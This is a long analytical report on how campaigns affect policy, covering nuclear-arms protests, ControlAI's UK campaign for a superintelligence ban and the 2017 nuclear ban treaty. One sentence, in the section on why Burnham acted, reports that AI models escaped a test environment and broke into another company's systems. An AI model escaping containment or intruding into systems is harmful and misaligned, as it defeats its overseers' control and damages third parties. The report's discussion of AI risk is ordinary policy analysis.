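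George H. W. Bush said in 1992 that "peace through strength" had worked. The history of the missiles in Europe partly supports him. In 1981 the Soviet Union refused to give up its missiles in exchange for American ones that did not yet exist. It agreed six years later, when the American missiles were in place. If the protesters had stopped the deployment in 1983, Moscow would have had less reason to give up its own. But Soviet negotiators first responded to the deployment by leaving the talks, and they offered nothing comparable until Gorbachev took over. Several former Soviet leaders have also denied that American military power forced them to act as they did. The American missiles in Europe were probably a necessary part of the bargain, but the evidence that the wider US build-up produced it is much weaker.

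Reagan's personal views matter most in explaining his second term. He had supported international control of atomic weapons in 1945, and at Reykjavik he was willing to go much further than his advisers wanted. Fear of losing an election cannot explain his position there, because he could not run again and the freeze movement had faded. His convictions are harder to separate from politics in his first term. In autumn 1983 he told Shultz that "if things get hotter and hotter and arms control remains an issue", he might propose eliminating all nuclear weapons to the Soviet leader. He seems to have wanted this all along, and public pressure gave him a reason to act on it.

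Gorbachev has the strongest claim to credit for the treaty, because the talks made no progress before him and his concession in February 1987 made it possible. He told the Politburo, the Soviet Union's ruling committee, that the concession would be "our response to the state of public opinion around the world". Wittner takes this as proof of the movement's influence, and Gorbachev did meet Western peace activists often. But he also wanted to cut military spending and had failed to get limits on US missile defence, so he might well have made the same concession without the movement.

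Protest had a less obvious effect on the American side. The United States had spent years telling anxious Europeans that it wanted the zero option. When Gorbachev accepted it, Shultz thought that backing out would be "political dynamite". Margaret Thatcher later admitted that she had gone along with the proposal in the hope that the Soviets would never accept it. European protesters had failed to stop the missile deployment in 1983, but they had pushed Western governments into making an offer they could not withdraw in 1987.

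### Demands, substitutes and the agenda

European protesters got roughly what they had demanded, but four years late. Cortright describes a 1987 meeting of German Greens who were glum about the treaty because they still saw the missiles' arrival as their defeat.

The United States and the Soviet Union never negotiated the freeze that American campaigners wanted, and the United States kept building new weapons throughout the 1980s. Instead, the two governments agreed a treaty on one class of missiles and, in 1991, another that reduced long-range weapons. Many campaigners would have preferred these reductions to a freeze, but that does not mean the campaign caused them. Wittner says the campaign had secured its objectives by the early 1990s, but by then the Cold War was over and both governments had much less reason to build nuclear weapons. The test ban campaigners also got a substitute for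 the treaty they wanted, and it was probably worse for disarmament because it left governments free to keep testing underground.

The freeze had its clearest effect on the political agenda. Reagan's officials stopped talking publicly about winning a nuclear war, and every major Democratic candidate for president in 1984 endorsed the freeze. But this influence also hurt the movement, because Reagan could adopt its language without its policy. His missile defence programme promised to make nuclear weapons obsolete, and Maar thinks it took the moral high ground away from the freeze. Cortright, reviewing Maar's later book in *Nuclear Anxieties, Then and Now* (2022), replies that the wider movement stayed strong after 1984. Activists later helped persuade Congress to cut off money for nuclear tests in 1992.

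### What larger studies of protest have found

A few cases cannot show how often protest works. Burstein and Linton (2002), in *The Impact of Political Parties, Interest Groups, and Social Movement Organizations on Public Policy*, reviewed a decade of articles in leading journals and found that political organisations of all kinds affected policy no more than half the time. Journals are more likely to publish positive results, so the true rate may be lower.

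*The War at Home* (McAdam and Su, 2002), the closest study in subject, compared protests against the Vietnam War with votes in Congress from 1965 to 1973. Large demonstrations were followed by more votes on the war, but those votes were less likely to favour peace. Protests with violence or property damage were followed by fewer votes, but those votes were more likely to favour peace. The freeze movement similarly got Congress to debate nuclear weapons repeatedly, but not to stop their production. However, a comparison over time cannot fully separate the effect of protests on Congress from the effect of Congress on protests.

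Other researchers have used the weather to get around this problem. Rain keeps people away from a rally but should be otherwise unrelated to local politics, so it works much like a natural experiment. *Do Political Protests Matter?* (Madestam, Shoag, Veuger and colleagues, 2013) compared places with and without rain on 15 April 2009, when the conservative Tea Party movement held rallies across the United States. Where it stayed dry, Republicans won more votes in the 2010 midterm elections, and sitting members of Congress voted more conservatively. Each extra protester added well over one Republican vote.

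*Agenda Seeding* (Wasow, 2020) examines Black-led protests between 1960 and 1972. The Democratic share of the presidential vote rose by 1.6 to 2.5 per cent in counties near nonviolent protests. Using rainfall, Wasow estimated that violent protests in 1968 moved white voters towards the Republicans by 1.5 to 7.9 per cent, probably enough to decide that year's election. Studies that use rainfall this way are better designed than most, but they assume that rain affects votes only through protest. *Rain, Rain, Go Away* (Mellon, 2024) lists nearly 200 other things that researchers have linked to the weather, many of which could also affect an election.

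None of these studies measured protest about nuclear weapons, and it is doubtful that findings about civil rights marches apply to a campaign about missiles. If the freeze moved votes by a similar amount, the effect was far too small to defeat Reagan, who won in 1984 by 18 points. But Richard Wirthlin, who drafted the re-election plan, recalled that fear of nuclear war was "a huge vulnerability", and that as late as that August the campaign thought Walter Mondale, the Democratic candidate, was close enough to win. Any electoral pressure on Reagan came from his campaign's fear of what voters might do, which a study of election results would miss.

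## Writing to and briefing members of the UK Parliament about AI

ControlAI is a non-profit that wants governments to ban superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at virtually all intellectual tasks. It has tried to influence the UK Parliament with about three full-time staff, who mostly ask politicians for meetings. By May 2026, 125 politicians had signed its statement. That November, the prime minister, Andy Burnham, made human control of AI the main goal of Britain's upcoming G20 presidency. The campaign has clearly changed what Parliament debates, but there is much less evidence that it changed Burnham's mind.

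### From cold contact to a bill

ControlAI began briefing UK politicians in September 2024 and had no contacts in Parliament. Its method, as described by García Martínez, in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, has five steps:

1. **Cold contact.** Staff write to members of every party and ask for a meeting.
2. **Briefing.** Usually two staff members explain the danger and answer questions. Of García Martínez's 140 introductory briefings up to February 2026, 126 were with the politicians themselves, and only 14 were with their aides alone.
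3. **Request.** They ask the politician to sign a short statement. It notes that leading scientists and the heads of AI companies have called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, warns that superintelligence would compromise national and global security, and asks the UK to deliver the binding regulation it has promised for the most powerful AI systems.
4. **Public support.** ControlAI publishes the names, and signatories introduce colleagues, write articles and speak in debates.
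5. **Parliamentary action.** Supporters ask ministers questions and propose amendments and bills, some of which ControlAI helps to draft.

Before the launch, several MPs and aides said nobody would sign a statement containing the word "extinction". They were wrong, although the first ten or so signatures took a long time. Signatures then grew steadily until 40 or 50 people had signed, after which supporters began recruiting one another. García Martínez also credits outside events, such as the spread of sexualised deepfakes, which made politicians more interested in AI generally.

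Labour, the governing party, had already accepted the statement's only policy demand. Its 2024 manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models" (LabourList, *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation*, 2025). A Labour MP could therefore sign without opposing official party policy.

### The record to December 2026

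The fullest account of the results is an evaluation that lgonza and a co-author posted on an effective altruism forum. By 5 May 2026, 93 members of the UK Parliament had signed, split almost equally between the elected House of Commons and the unelected House of Lords. The other 32 signatories sat in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

About 48.5 per cent of the briefed politicians who did not already support the campaign signed afterwards. That is a high rate, but people who accept a meeting are probably more open to the argument than those who ignore the invitation. If the rate applied to all of the roughly 160 meetings, briefings would have produced about 78 signatures, and the other 47 or so people would have signed another way, such as by replying to an email.

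The House of Lords debated the subject twice in January 2026, once on an international moratorium. In March Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, proposed an amendment to a cybersecurity bill that would let a minister order data centres or AI systems to shut down in an emergency. ControlAI helped draft the amendment, and 11 MPs from three parties co-sponsored it. The government later rejected the idea of such a "kill switch", according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*.

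On 8 September Sobel introduced a bill to ban the development, deployment and operation of superintelligence in the UK. ControlAI had drafted this bill too, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026). Three days later more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked Burnham to support the bill and to use the G20 presidency to seek an international agreement. The government replied that the bill was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). Parliament scheduled the bill's next stage for 13 November, but bills from individual MPs rarely become law without government support.

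### Briefings compared with constituents' emails

ControlAI also offers an online tool that helps people write to their representatives. ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, posting as Andrea (2026), counted more than 160,000 messages to US and UK lawmakers by January 2026. Most must have gone to US lawmakers, because the campaign's UK subscribers had sent just over 10,000 emails by May. lgonza and the co-author credit those emails with directly producing only about 5 to 10 signatories.

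This works out at one signatory for every 1,000 to 2,000 emails, compared with one for about every two briefings. The gap in hours of work is much smaller. Three people working for 16 months put in about 7,000 hours, or around 60 for each signatory. If an email takes five minutes, emailing takes 80 to 170 hours of unpaid volunteer time for each signatory.

García Martínez thinks constituents' emails also made MPs more willing to accept a meeting. If so, some signatures credited to briefings are partly due to those emails. ControlAI could check this by asking its subscribers in a random half of constituencies to email their MPs, then comparing how many MPs in each half agreed to be briefed.

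### The comparison with eight other campaigns

lgonza and the co-author compared ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and concluded that it was among the fastest and most efficient in recent political history. Both belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that collaborates with ControlAI and counts some of its staff among its founders. ControlAI also commented on a draft. The authors disclose all of this and published their figures so that others could criticise them.

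| Campaign | What supporters signed or joined | Supporters | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | Statement on AI risk and regulation | 125, about 46 of them MPs | 16 months |
| Zero Hour | Support for a climate and nature bill | 192 MPs and 54 peers | 5.5 years |
| People's Pledge | Call for a referendum on the EU | 87 MPs | 12 months |
| Friends of the Earth's Big Ask | Motion for a climate law | 412 MPs | 3.5 years |
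| Conservative Environment Network | Broad environmental principles | Over 130 at its peak | 15 years |
| Net Zero Scrutiny Group | Letters against net-zero policies | About 50 | 3 years |
| Results UK | Parliamentary groups on its issues | Over 375 | 40 years |
| Palestine Solidarity Campaign | Pledge for local councillors | 1,152 councillors | 2 months |
| Greenpeace's Climate Vote | Pledge for voters | 223,737 voters | 12 months |

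The comparison favours ControlAI, because its total includes peers and members of the devolved legislatures, while several others count only MPs. ControlAI recruited about 35 MPs a year. Zero Hour also averaged 35 a year, and the People's Pledge won 87 in about 12 months.

ControlAI did start with a much less familiar subject. Polls showed 61 per cent support for a referendum before the People's Pledge began, whereas only one sitting legislator anywhere, the US congressman Ted Lieu, had signed a statement on extinction from AI before ControlAI's campaign. The campaigns chosen for comparison were also well known and fairly successful, so matching them is an achievement. ControlAI's record is better evidence that a small team can win attention for a new issue than that ControlAI recruits unusually fast.

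Collecting signatures also doesn't guarantee that a bill will become law. Zero Hour had about twice as many supporters as ControlAI, but MPs voted in January 2025 to adjourn the debate on Zero Hour's bill.

### How the Big Ask led to a law

The Big Ask campaign won the law it sought. Friends of the Earth launched it in May 2005 with the musician Thom Yorke, to demand legally binding cuts in greenhouse gas emissions. Around 200,000 people wrote to their MPs, more than 100 organisations joined a coalition, and 412 MPs, or 64 per cent of the Commons, signed a motion in support. The government announced a climate bill 18 months after the launch, and the Climate Change Act became law in November 2008. It was the first national law to set binding long-term limits on emissions.

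Signing a parliamentary motion commits an MP to very little, and lgonza and the co-author think ControlAI's request demands more. But ministers could tell from 412 signatures that a bill would pass, while 46 MPs are only 7 per cent of the Commons. Friends of the Earth also had 10 to 20 people working on Parliament, and most MPs already accepted that climate change was a problem.

Party competition also helped. The Conservative leader, David Cameron, was trying to win over green voters and backed a climate bill in 2006, so Labour risked looking less serious about the issue than its opponents. Some climate legislation would probably have passed without the campaign, but binding targets seem less likely to have arrived as early as 2008. Campaigners had wanted annual targets, but the Act set limits for five-year periods.

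By autumn 2026, no party leader had taken on a role like Cameron's in support of the superintelligence ban. The closest was Ed Davey of the Liberal Democrats, who called in September for a treaty to pause work on superintelligence, but his party was not competing with Labour to form the next government.

### Experiments on legislators

A count of signatures can't show who would have supported the cause without being asked. Researchers in the United States have dealt with this by randomly choosing which legislators a campaign contacts.

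In *Does Grassroots Lobbying Work?* (2009), Daniel Bergan worked with groups that wanted smoke-free workplaces in New Hampshire. Their supporters emailed a random selection of state legislators, which raised support in an important vote by about 20 percentage points. In *Call Your Legislator* (2015), Bergan and Richard Cole tested phone calls about an anti-bullying bill in Michigan and found that they raised support by about 12 points. Each result comes from one bill and a small number of legislators, so the true effects could be much smaller or larger.

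In *Can Learning Constituency Opinion Affect How Legislators Vote?* (2011), Daniel Butler and David Nickerson polled more than 10,000 people in New Mexico about a proposed tax rebate and sent a random half of the state's House members the results for their own districts. Those members were much more likely than the other half to vote as their constituents wanted. Some became less likely to support the rebate because they learned it was less popular in their districts than they might have assumed.

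Meetings with lobbyists have been less effective. *The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer) reports four experiments in two state legislatures, none of which found that lobbying increased legislators' support. *Social Lobbying* (Grose, Lopez, Sadhwani and Yoshinaka, 2022) found that meetings in a legislator's office had no clear effect but that meetings in a social setting did. This fits García Martínez's advice to accept an MP's offer to buy coffee, even when time is short.

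These findings are hard to reconcile with ControlAI's rate of nearly one in two. Briefings may work better on subjects politicians don't yet have an opinion about. Or many signatories may have already agreed with the statement and only needed to be asked, in which case the briefings mostly recorded support that already existed.

The results for emails and calls probably overstate what British constituents can do. A member of New Hampshire's House represents about 3,400 people and may notice a dozen emails, whereas an MP has more than 70,000 voters and already receives many emails. British parties also tell their MPs how to vote on most bills, and few MPs disobey. MPs are freer to decide whether to sign a statement, so the American findings are a better guide to that than to votes on government legislation. The findings provide no evidence about peers, who have no constituents and supplied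 about half of ControlAI's signatures at Westminster.

Butler and Nickerson's result may be the most useful for campaigners, because a poll of the constituency includes people who never write to their MP. Emails can mislead an MP about local opinion, as letters to Congress did before the test ban vote.

### Who gets to meet ministers

Political donations can also affect who gets to meet legislators and their senior staff. In *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (2016), Kalla and Broockman had an advocacy group request meetings with 191 members of the US Congress. All the proposed visitors had donated to political campaigns, but the group revealed this only to a random selection of the offices. The member or chief of staff attended 12.5 per cent of the time when the office was told the visitors were donors, compared with 2.4 per cent when it was told only that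 they were constituents.

Donations probably matter less to an MP, because British law tightly limits what candidates may spend, but access to ministers is still very uneven. lgonza and a co-author searched official records from late 2024 to the end of 2025 and found at least 530 meetings between ministers and the AI industry or its allies, compared with about one for ControlAI. At the technology department, industry voices outnumbered all others by almost nine to one. Google and its AI company DeepMind had 37 meetings there, while all organisations outside the industry combined had 28.

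The paper acknowledges that the comparison is not like for like, because ControlAI concentrates on ordinary MPs and peers, while meeting companies is part of a minister's job. Many of the 530 meetings may have had little to do with safety rules. But ministers decide which bills get time in Parliament, so the companies were meeting the people with the most power over whether an AI bill appeared.

### Why Burnham acted in November

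The government had earlier shown little patience with warnings of disaster. "We reject the doomsayers and the pessimists," the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said in February 2025 (*Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*). He still intended to legally require AI companies to submit their models for testing, according to Transformer's *The AI Security era has begun*. AI was largely peripheral to Andy Burnham's programme when he became prime minister in July 2026, according to commentators in Barker's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* (2026).

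On 30 November Burnham told a committee of senior MPs that AI was at a tipping point and that humans had to stay in control of it. He wants the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI in 2027. According to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), he said the intervention had come from the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests frontier models, and from conversations with AI companies and other leaders.

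The AI Security Institute's directors wrote to Burnham the day before he spoke (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). They warned that companies were using AI to build their next models and that capabilities might outrun people's ability to control them. They also found "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. Of all the possible causes, the letter matches Burnham's argument most closely. But the institute is part of the government, and a letter sent the day before a speech may have been written to support a decision already made. The institute's advice over the preceding weeks probably mattered more.

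On 28 November Burnham spoke to Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. Burnham told MPs that some people in the industry were worried and had said intervention was needed. This made it politically easier to act, since ministers usually expect companies to resist new rules. It also means the industry's better access does not always work against regulation.

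A cyberattack had forced the Department for Work and Pensions to take services offline the week before, and Burnham said that AI tools had enabled it. The National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. The attack explains why he ordered a review of the government's defences and may explain some of the urgency. It can't explain why AI was to lead the G20 agenda, because Burnham had promised that in September. Criminals' use of AI is also a different problem from AI that nobody can control.

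Burnham called it "unbelievable" how quickly AI had become a prominent issue since July. That month OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of the company Hugging Face. In September one Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned in protest, and another, Evan Hubinger, put the chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent (LBC, *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*). "I know how worried people are," Burnham told the United Nations later that month (LBC, *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*). He may have been responding to voters, to the events that worried them, or both.

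The best evidence that ControlAI's campaign had an effect is its supporters' letter of 11 September, which asked Burnham to use the G20 presidency to pursue an international agreement. Within weeks he announced that he would. But the presidency was an obvious opportunity, and others were pressing him too. More than 20 countries had backed a Finnish-led call for human control of AI, and Darren Jones, a former cabinet minister, publicly urged Burnham to sign it (Nation.Cymru's *Burnham urged to back international call for tougher AI rules*). ControlAI had briefed the prime minister's office by May 2026, but Keir Starmer was still prime minister then.

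Burnham would very probably have said much the same in November if ControlAI had never existed. The institute, the companies and the attack reached him directly, and he did not adopt the ban that ControlAI wants. The campaign's effect on Parliament is easier to establish. Without it, there would probably have been no Sobel bill in 2026, and fewer MPs would have known enough about the subject to question a prime minister on it.

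The statement's main demand remains unmet, even in Parliament. Ministers intend to seek international agreement before introducing a domestic AI bill, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Parliament's human rights committee had asked for such a bill, and Labour had promised binding rules more than two years earlier.

### Objections to the ban and to the campaign

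Starmer's government said the UK already regulated AI through bodies that oversee particular industries (City AM's *MPs push for stricter AI rules as UK lags*). This is a reasonable answer for AI used in banks or hospitals, but it leaves nobody clearly responsible for a dangerous model before anyone uses it.

Others worry about harm to the AI industry. When Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, warned about extinction in 2023, Matthew Lesh of the free-market Institute of Economic Affairs replied that "fear mongering risks setting fire to a nascent industry" (Guido Fawkes' *Think Tanks Cautious on Rishi’s AI Announcement* (2023)). ControlAI answers that it supports specialised AI for science and medicine and wants to ban only superintelligence. This distinction is hard to write into law. Sobel's bill defines superintelligence as a system that could seriously damage national security because it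 can neutralise or circumvent the authorities. Developers may not know whether a model can do this until they have built it, so the bill also covers "precursors". Depending on how ministers defined precursors, the restrictions could cover a good deal of ordinary AI research.

Some people who take the danger seriously would rather slow AI development than ban part of it. Jones asked for a treaty on the safe development of superintelligence, and the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have called for "pacing". Miotti rejects slowing down because it "would do nothing to mitigate the extinction threat" (Miotti, in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*). He overstates his case, because researchers could use the extra time to look for ways to control such systems, though he is right that a slower pace does not help if they never find one.

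A British ban would also leave American and Chinese companies free to continue, and President Trump told the United Nations in September that he would encourage superintelligence. Two peers who support a prohibition reply that it would benefit every country. Browne (2026), a former defence secretary, argues that no state gains from a technology that nobody can control. Lord Hunt adds that countries racing to build superintelligence could lose control of their own military systems (Hunt, in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*). These arguments give governments a reason to want a ban that everyone obeys, but a government that accepts them could still refuse to sign if it expects its rivals to cheat.

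Critics could also object that ControlAI collects signatures for regulation while campaigning for prohibition. García Martínez says openly that staff raised the case for a ban once politicians understood the problem better, and insists on giving every party the same message. Still, signing the statement did not mean endorsing a ban, so the 125 signatures don't show how much support a ban has in Parliament. A better measure is the number of people who endorsed a ban when they wrote to Burnham in September, which was about 70.

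## The 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons

A ban on superintelligence might have to begin without the countries that are building it. Campaigners against nuclear weapons have already tried this approach. In July 2017, 122 countries adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, but all nine nuclear-armed states stayed out of the negotiations. Supporters hope the treaty will stigmatize the weapons so strongly that even governments that never join will give them up. It has bound its members since January 2021, but there is little sign so far that it has constrained other countries.

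### Making a treaty without the nuclear powers

The older Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, recognises five nuclear powers: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. Every other member promises never to acquire nuclear weapons, and all members promise to negotiate in good faith on disarmament. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving. By about 2010, many members without nuclear weapons thought the five were not keeping their promise on disarmament.

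In response, the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN), which doctors started in Australia in 2007, and several sympathetic governments shifted the discussion from the balance of missiles to what a nuclear explosion does to people. Norway, Mexico and Austria hosted conferences in 2013 and 2014 at which doctors, aid workers and survivors gave evidence. The main conclusion was that no country or aid agency could properly help the survivors of even one explosion in a city. Attendance grew from 127 governments at the first conference to 158 at the third.

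Austria then pledged to work for a legal ban on nuclear weapons, since treaties already prohibited biological and chemical weapons. More than 100 governments endorsed the pledge and took the idea to the UN General Assembly, where the nuclear powers have no veto. In December 2016 the Assembly voted 113 to 35 to open negotiations.

The Netherlands was the only NATO member at the talks and the only country to vote against the finished treaty. Singapore abstained. The Dutch government had been reluctant to attend, but about 45,000 people signed a petition for a ban, which forced a debate in parliament, and parliament asked the government to take part. The petition helped bring the Netherlands to the talks but did not change its policy. Iran and Saudi Arabia voted for the treaty but did not go on to sign it, so a vote in favour was not always a commitment to join.

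The treaty needed 50 ratifications to enter into force. By December 2026 it had 75 parties, and another 26 countries had signed but not ratified it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. weapons conference, warning of AI use, urges nuclear nations* (2026). More than half of the world's countries have at least signed. Growth has slowed, as the treaty already had 73 parties in February 2025, according to the United Nations' *States Parties to Treaty on Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons*.

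ICAN won the 2017 Nobel Peace Prize for its part in bringing about the treaty. Austria and Mexico might well have pursued a ban without ICAN. It probably made more difference to how many small countries attended and voted, because few of those countries employ disarmament specialists and ICAN's members briefed them.

### What the treaty forbids

A country that is party to the treaty may not develop, test, produce, possess, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons. It may not let another country station them on its territory or help anyone do what the treaty prohibits. It also has to help victims of nuclear use and testing in areas under its control, and clean up contaminated land.

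Nearly all the parties had already renounced nuclear weapons under the NPT, so for them the treaty mainly adds bans on threats, hosting and assistance. Those bans matter most to US allies. Germany, for example, could not join while American bombs remained at a German air base and German pilots trained to drop them.

The treaty's verification provisions are thin. Each party must keep at least the International Atomic Energy Agency inspections it had when the treaty took effect for it, and a party without an inspection agreement must accept the agency's standard one. The treaty does not require the stricter inspections the agency developed in the 1990s, after it missed Iraq's secret weapons programme.

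A nuclear-armed state can join the treaty in two ways. It can disarm first and let an international authority check that it has done so, or it can join first, take its weapons out of service immediately and destroy them under an agreed plan. The parties decided in 2022 that the second route may take up to ten years. They have yet to choose the authority, and were still discussing how to verify disarmament in late 2026, according to VietnamPlus' *Vietnam lays out three action priorities at first TPNW Review Conference*. These gaps do no harm while no party has warheads, but they would become a serious problem if one did, because inspectors would have to confirm that an object was a real warhead without learning how it was built.

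### Stigma as a way to constrain outsiders

Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The status of the TPNW* argues that every country that joins the treaty, or even stops opposing it, adds to the political pressure for disarmament. As membership grows, owning nuclear weapons should look less like a mark of great-power status and more like a breach of a common standard. It would then be harder for allied governments to host the weapons, for companies to borrow money to make them, and for politicians to vote for new ones. In The Astana Times' *UN Nuclear Ban Treaty Gets Majority of States on Board*, Melissa Parke, who runs ICAN, describes the countries that have or endorse nuclear weapons as a shrinking minority.

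The campaigners had in mind the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines. The United States, Russia and China stayed out of it, but the legal trade in mines almost stopped, and the United States hardly used them afterwards. A 2008 treaty banned cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area. In 2016 Textron, the last American manufacturer, said it would stop making them, citing weak orders and the political climate.

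The bans on mines and cluster munitions have both since weakened. Russia has used mines on a huge scale in Ukraine, and the United States supplied Ukraine with cluster munitions from 2023 and with anti-personnel mines from 2024. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have left the mine treaty because they fear a Russian attack. Stigma seems to have restrained governments while their armies thought they could manage without the weapon, but not when they feared for their country's survival. Governments keep nuclear weapons for that situation, so the precedents are less encouraging than they looked in 2017. Another difference is that no country with nuclear weapons has joined the nuclear ban, whereas Britain, France and many other countries that had owned mines joined the mine treaty.

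### Banks, cities and public opinion

Investors' decisions offer some evidence that stigma has an effect. In January 2018 ABP, the pension fund for Dutch public employees and one of Europe's largest, said it would sell its investments in companies that make nuclear weapons. In a series of reports, ICAN and the Dutch peace group PAX counted 338 financial institutions with substantial investments in such companies in 2021, and 260 in early 2025.

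The treaty's contribution is harder to identify. Norway's state oil fund began excluding nuclear-weapon makers more than a decade before the treaty existed, and some European investors have relaxed their rules on arms companies since Russia invaded Ukraine. Selling shares only changes who owns them. The companies' main customers are governments, which still pay for warheads and missiles. No large contractor is known to have left nuclear work because of the treaty in the way that Textron left cluster munitions.

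City councils in New York, Paris, Berlin and elsewhere have endorsed the ban, and members of many national parliaments have signed a pledge to work for it. Neither group can remove nuclear weapons from service. A legislator's pledge matters more if her party might govern, though even then it may have no effect. Australia's Labor Party, for example, promised in 2018 to sign the treaty if it won office, but it has governed since 2022 without signing.

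Baron, Gibbons and Herzog found in a 2020 paper that about 75 per cent of the Japanese public wanted Japan to join the treaty, but that support fell when people read arguments against it. *Antinormative Messaging, Group Cues, and the Nuclear Ban Treaty* (2022), by the same researchers, found that official criticism also reduced support among the 1,219 Americans they tested. Japan's government has not joined, and evidently expects few voters to punish it for that.

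Support for a treaty is also a poor guide to what people would accept in a war. For *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017), Sagan and Valentino asked Americans to imagine a war in which invading Iran would kill 20,000 American soldiers. About 60 per cent said they would approve of a nuclear strike instead, even if it killed 2 million Iranian civilians. The survey dates from 2015, before the treaty, so it cannot show whether the campaign has changed anyone's mind. It suggests that the stigma against nuclear weapons was weak to begin with in the United States, the country with the most influence over the others.

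### Allied governments

US allies are mostly democracies, so they should be the first countries outside the treaty to respond to stigma, and for a while some did. Germany, Norway, Belgium and the Netherlands sent observers to the parties' first meeting in 2022. Neither Japan nor any NATO country sent observers to the review conference in December 2026, according to Jiji Press' *核禁条約、再検討会議が閉幕*, although the mayors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki attended.

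The debate in Europe has moved the other way. France has offered to deploy its nuclear weapons in other European countries, plans to enlarge its arsenal and will no longer publish its size, according to VietNamNet's *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm*. Britain is buying aircraft that can carry American nuclear bombs. Russia's invasion of Ukraine explains most of this change. The treaty has done little to reduce European governments' reliance on nuclear weapons.

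### The nuclear powers' objections

On the day of the vote in 2017, the United States, Britain and France said they did not intend ever to join. They argued that the ban ignored why countries keep nuclear weapons, and that deterrence had kept the peace in Europe and North Asia for over 70 years. All five recognised nuclear powers said in the White House's *P5 Statement on Preventing Nuclear War and Avoiding Arms Races* (2022) that nuclear weapons, for as long as they exist, should "serve defensive purposes, deter aggression, and prevent war".

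Parties to the treaty call nuclear deterrence a mistaken idea that endangers everyone. Seventy years without a nuclear war is weaker evidence for deterrence than it sounds, because even if the risk were 1 per cent a year, the world would have about an even chance of avoiding nuclear war for that long. But the record does not show that the world would be safer without the weapons. If deterrence has prevented large conventional wars, abolition might bring some of them back, and a country losing such a war could build nuclear weapons again.

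The nuclear powers also said that the ban would undermine the NPT by giving countries a rival treaty with weaker inspections. There is little sign of this. The ban's parties insist that the two treaties complement each other, and no country has left the NPT for the ban.

A more troubling objection is that stigma affects only countries where citizens can campaign. ICAN can lobby in London or The Hague but not in Pyongyang, and it has little hope of influencing Moscow or Beijing. If stigma worked well, it might disarm democracies and leave their rivals armed. ICAN replies that the treaty binds all its members equally and that it wants all nine states to disarm. But this doesn't address which states would likely disarm first, and every effect described above, on pension funds, city councils and parliaments, occurred in a democracy. So far the effects have been too small for the imbalance to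 matter.

### New START and what followed it

The 2017 ban treaty has 75 members, but it covers no warheads. The United States and Russia, which own most of the world's warheads, limited their long-range ones for decades through treaties with each other. The last of these, New START, took effect in 2011 and allowed each side 1,550 deployed long-range warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. The two governments exchanged data twice a year and notified each other when they moved weapons, and each could make up to 18 inspections a year on the other's territory.

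Inspections under New START, the treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, stopped in 2020 because of covid-19 and never resumed, since Russia suspended its participation in 2023. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. President Putin had offered to keep to its main limits for another year if the United States did the same, but President Trump turned him down. According to *Садитесь, тройка!*, a report in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, Washington did not want to cap its arsenal while China was expanding its own. Some Cold War agreements on avoiding accidents and misunderstandings still apply, but none limits how many weapons either side may have.

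On 19 November Trump, Putin and China's president, Xi Jinping, met for 80 minutes in Shenzhen, the first summit of the three. They promised "a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks" but agreed on no limits or timetable, the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) reports. In *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), the association's director, Daryl Kimball, calls this useful but badly inadequate. He notes that the five recognised nuclear powers have held such a dialogue since 2010 without tangible results.

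China has long said that the two larger powers must make deep cuts before it will accept limits. Xi left this demand out of his statement before the summit, but it is unclear whether the omission matters. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* suggests that all three countries start by promising to announce missile launches in advance. It also suggests that China could accept New START's old limit of 700 deployed missiles and bombers, because China would probably stay below 700 even if it loaded every launcher it has. Such a limit would not shrink any arsenal, but it might reassure the United States about how far China intends to build up.

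### Talk of new tests

Only North Korea is known to have exploded a nuclear device since 1998, and its last test was in 2017. That restraint is now less secure. In 2023, Russia withdrew its ratification of the 1996 test ban. Trump's 2025 announcement of US tests was unclear, partly because the department he instructed does not test warheads (Lewis and Stein, *A Return to Nuclear Testing*, 2025). American officials accuse China of resuming testing and have quietly met Chinese officials to discuss it.

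In September 2026 the United States set off a large underground explosion in Nevada. The NNSA, the agency in charge of American warheads, said the blast used chemical explosives and was meant to improve the detection of small nuclear tests (NNSA, 2026). A month later the government had still not said clearly whether it would resume nuclear explosions, according to Türkiye Gazetesi's *ABD'den nükleer test hamlesi! Yerin 300 metre altında patlattılar*.

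### Two review conferences

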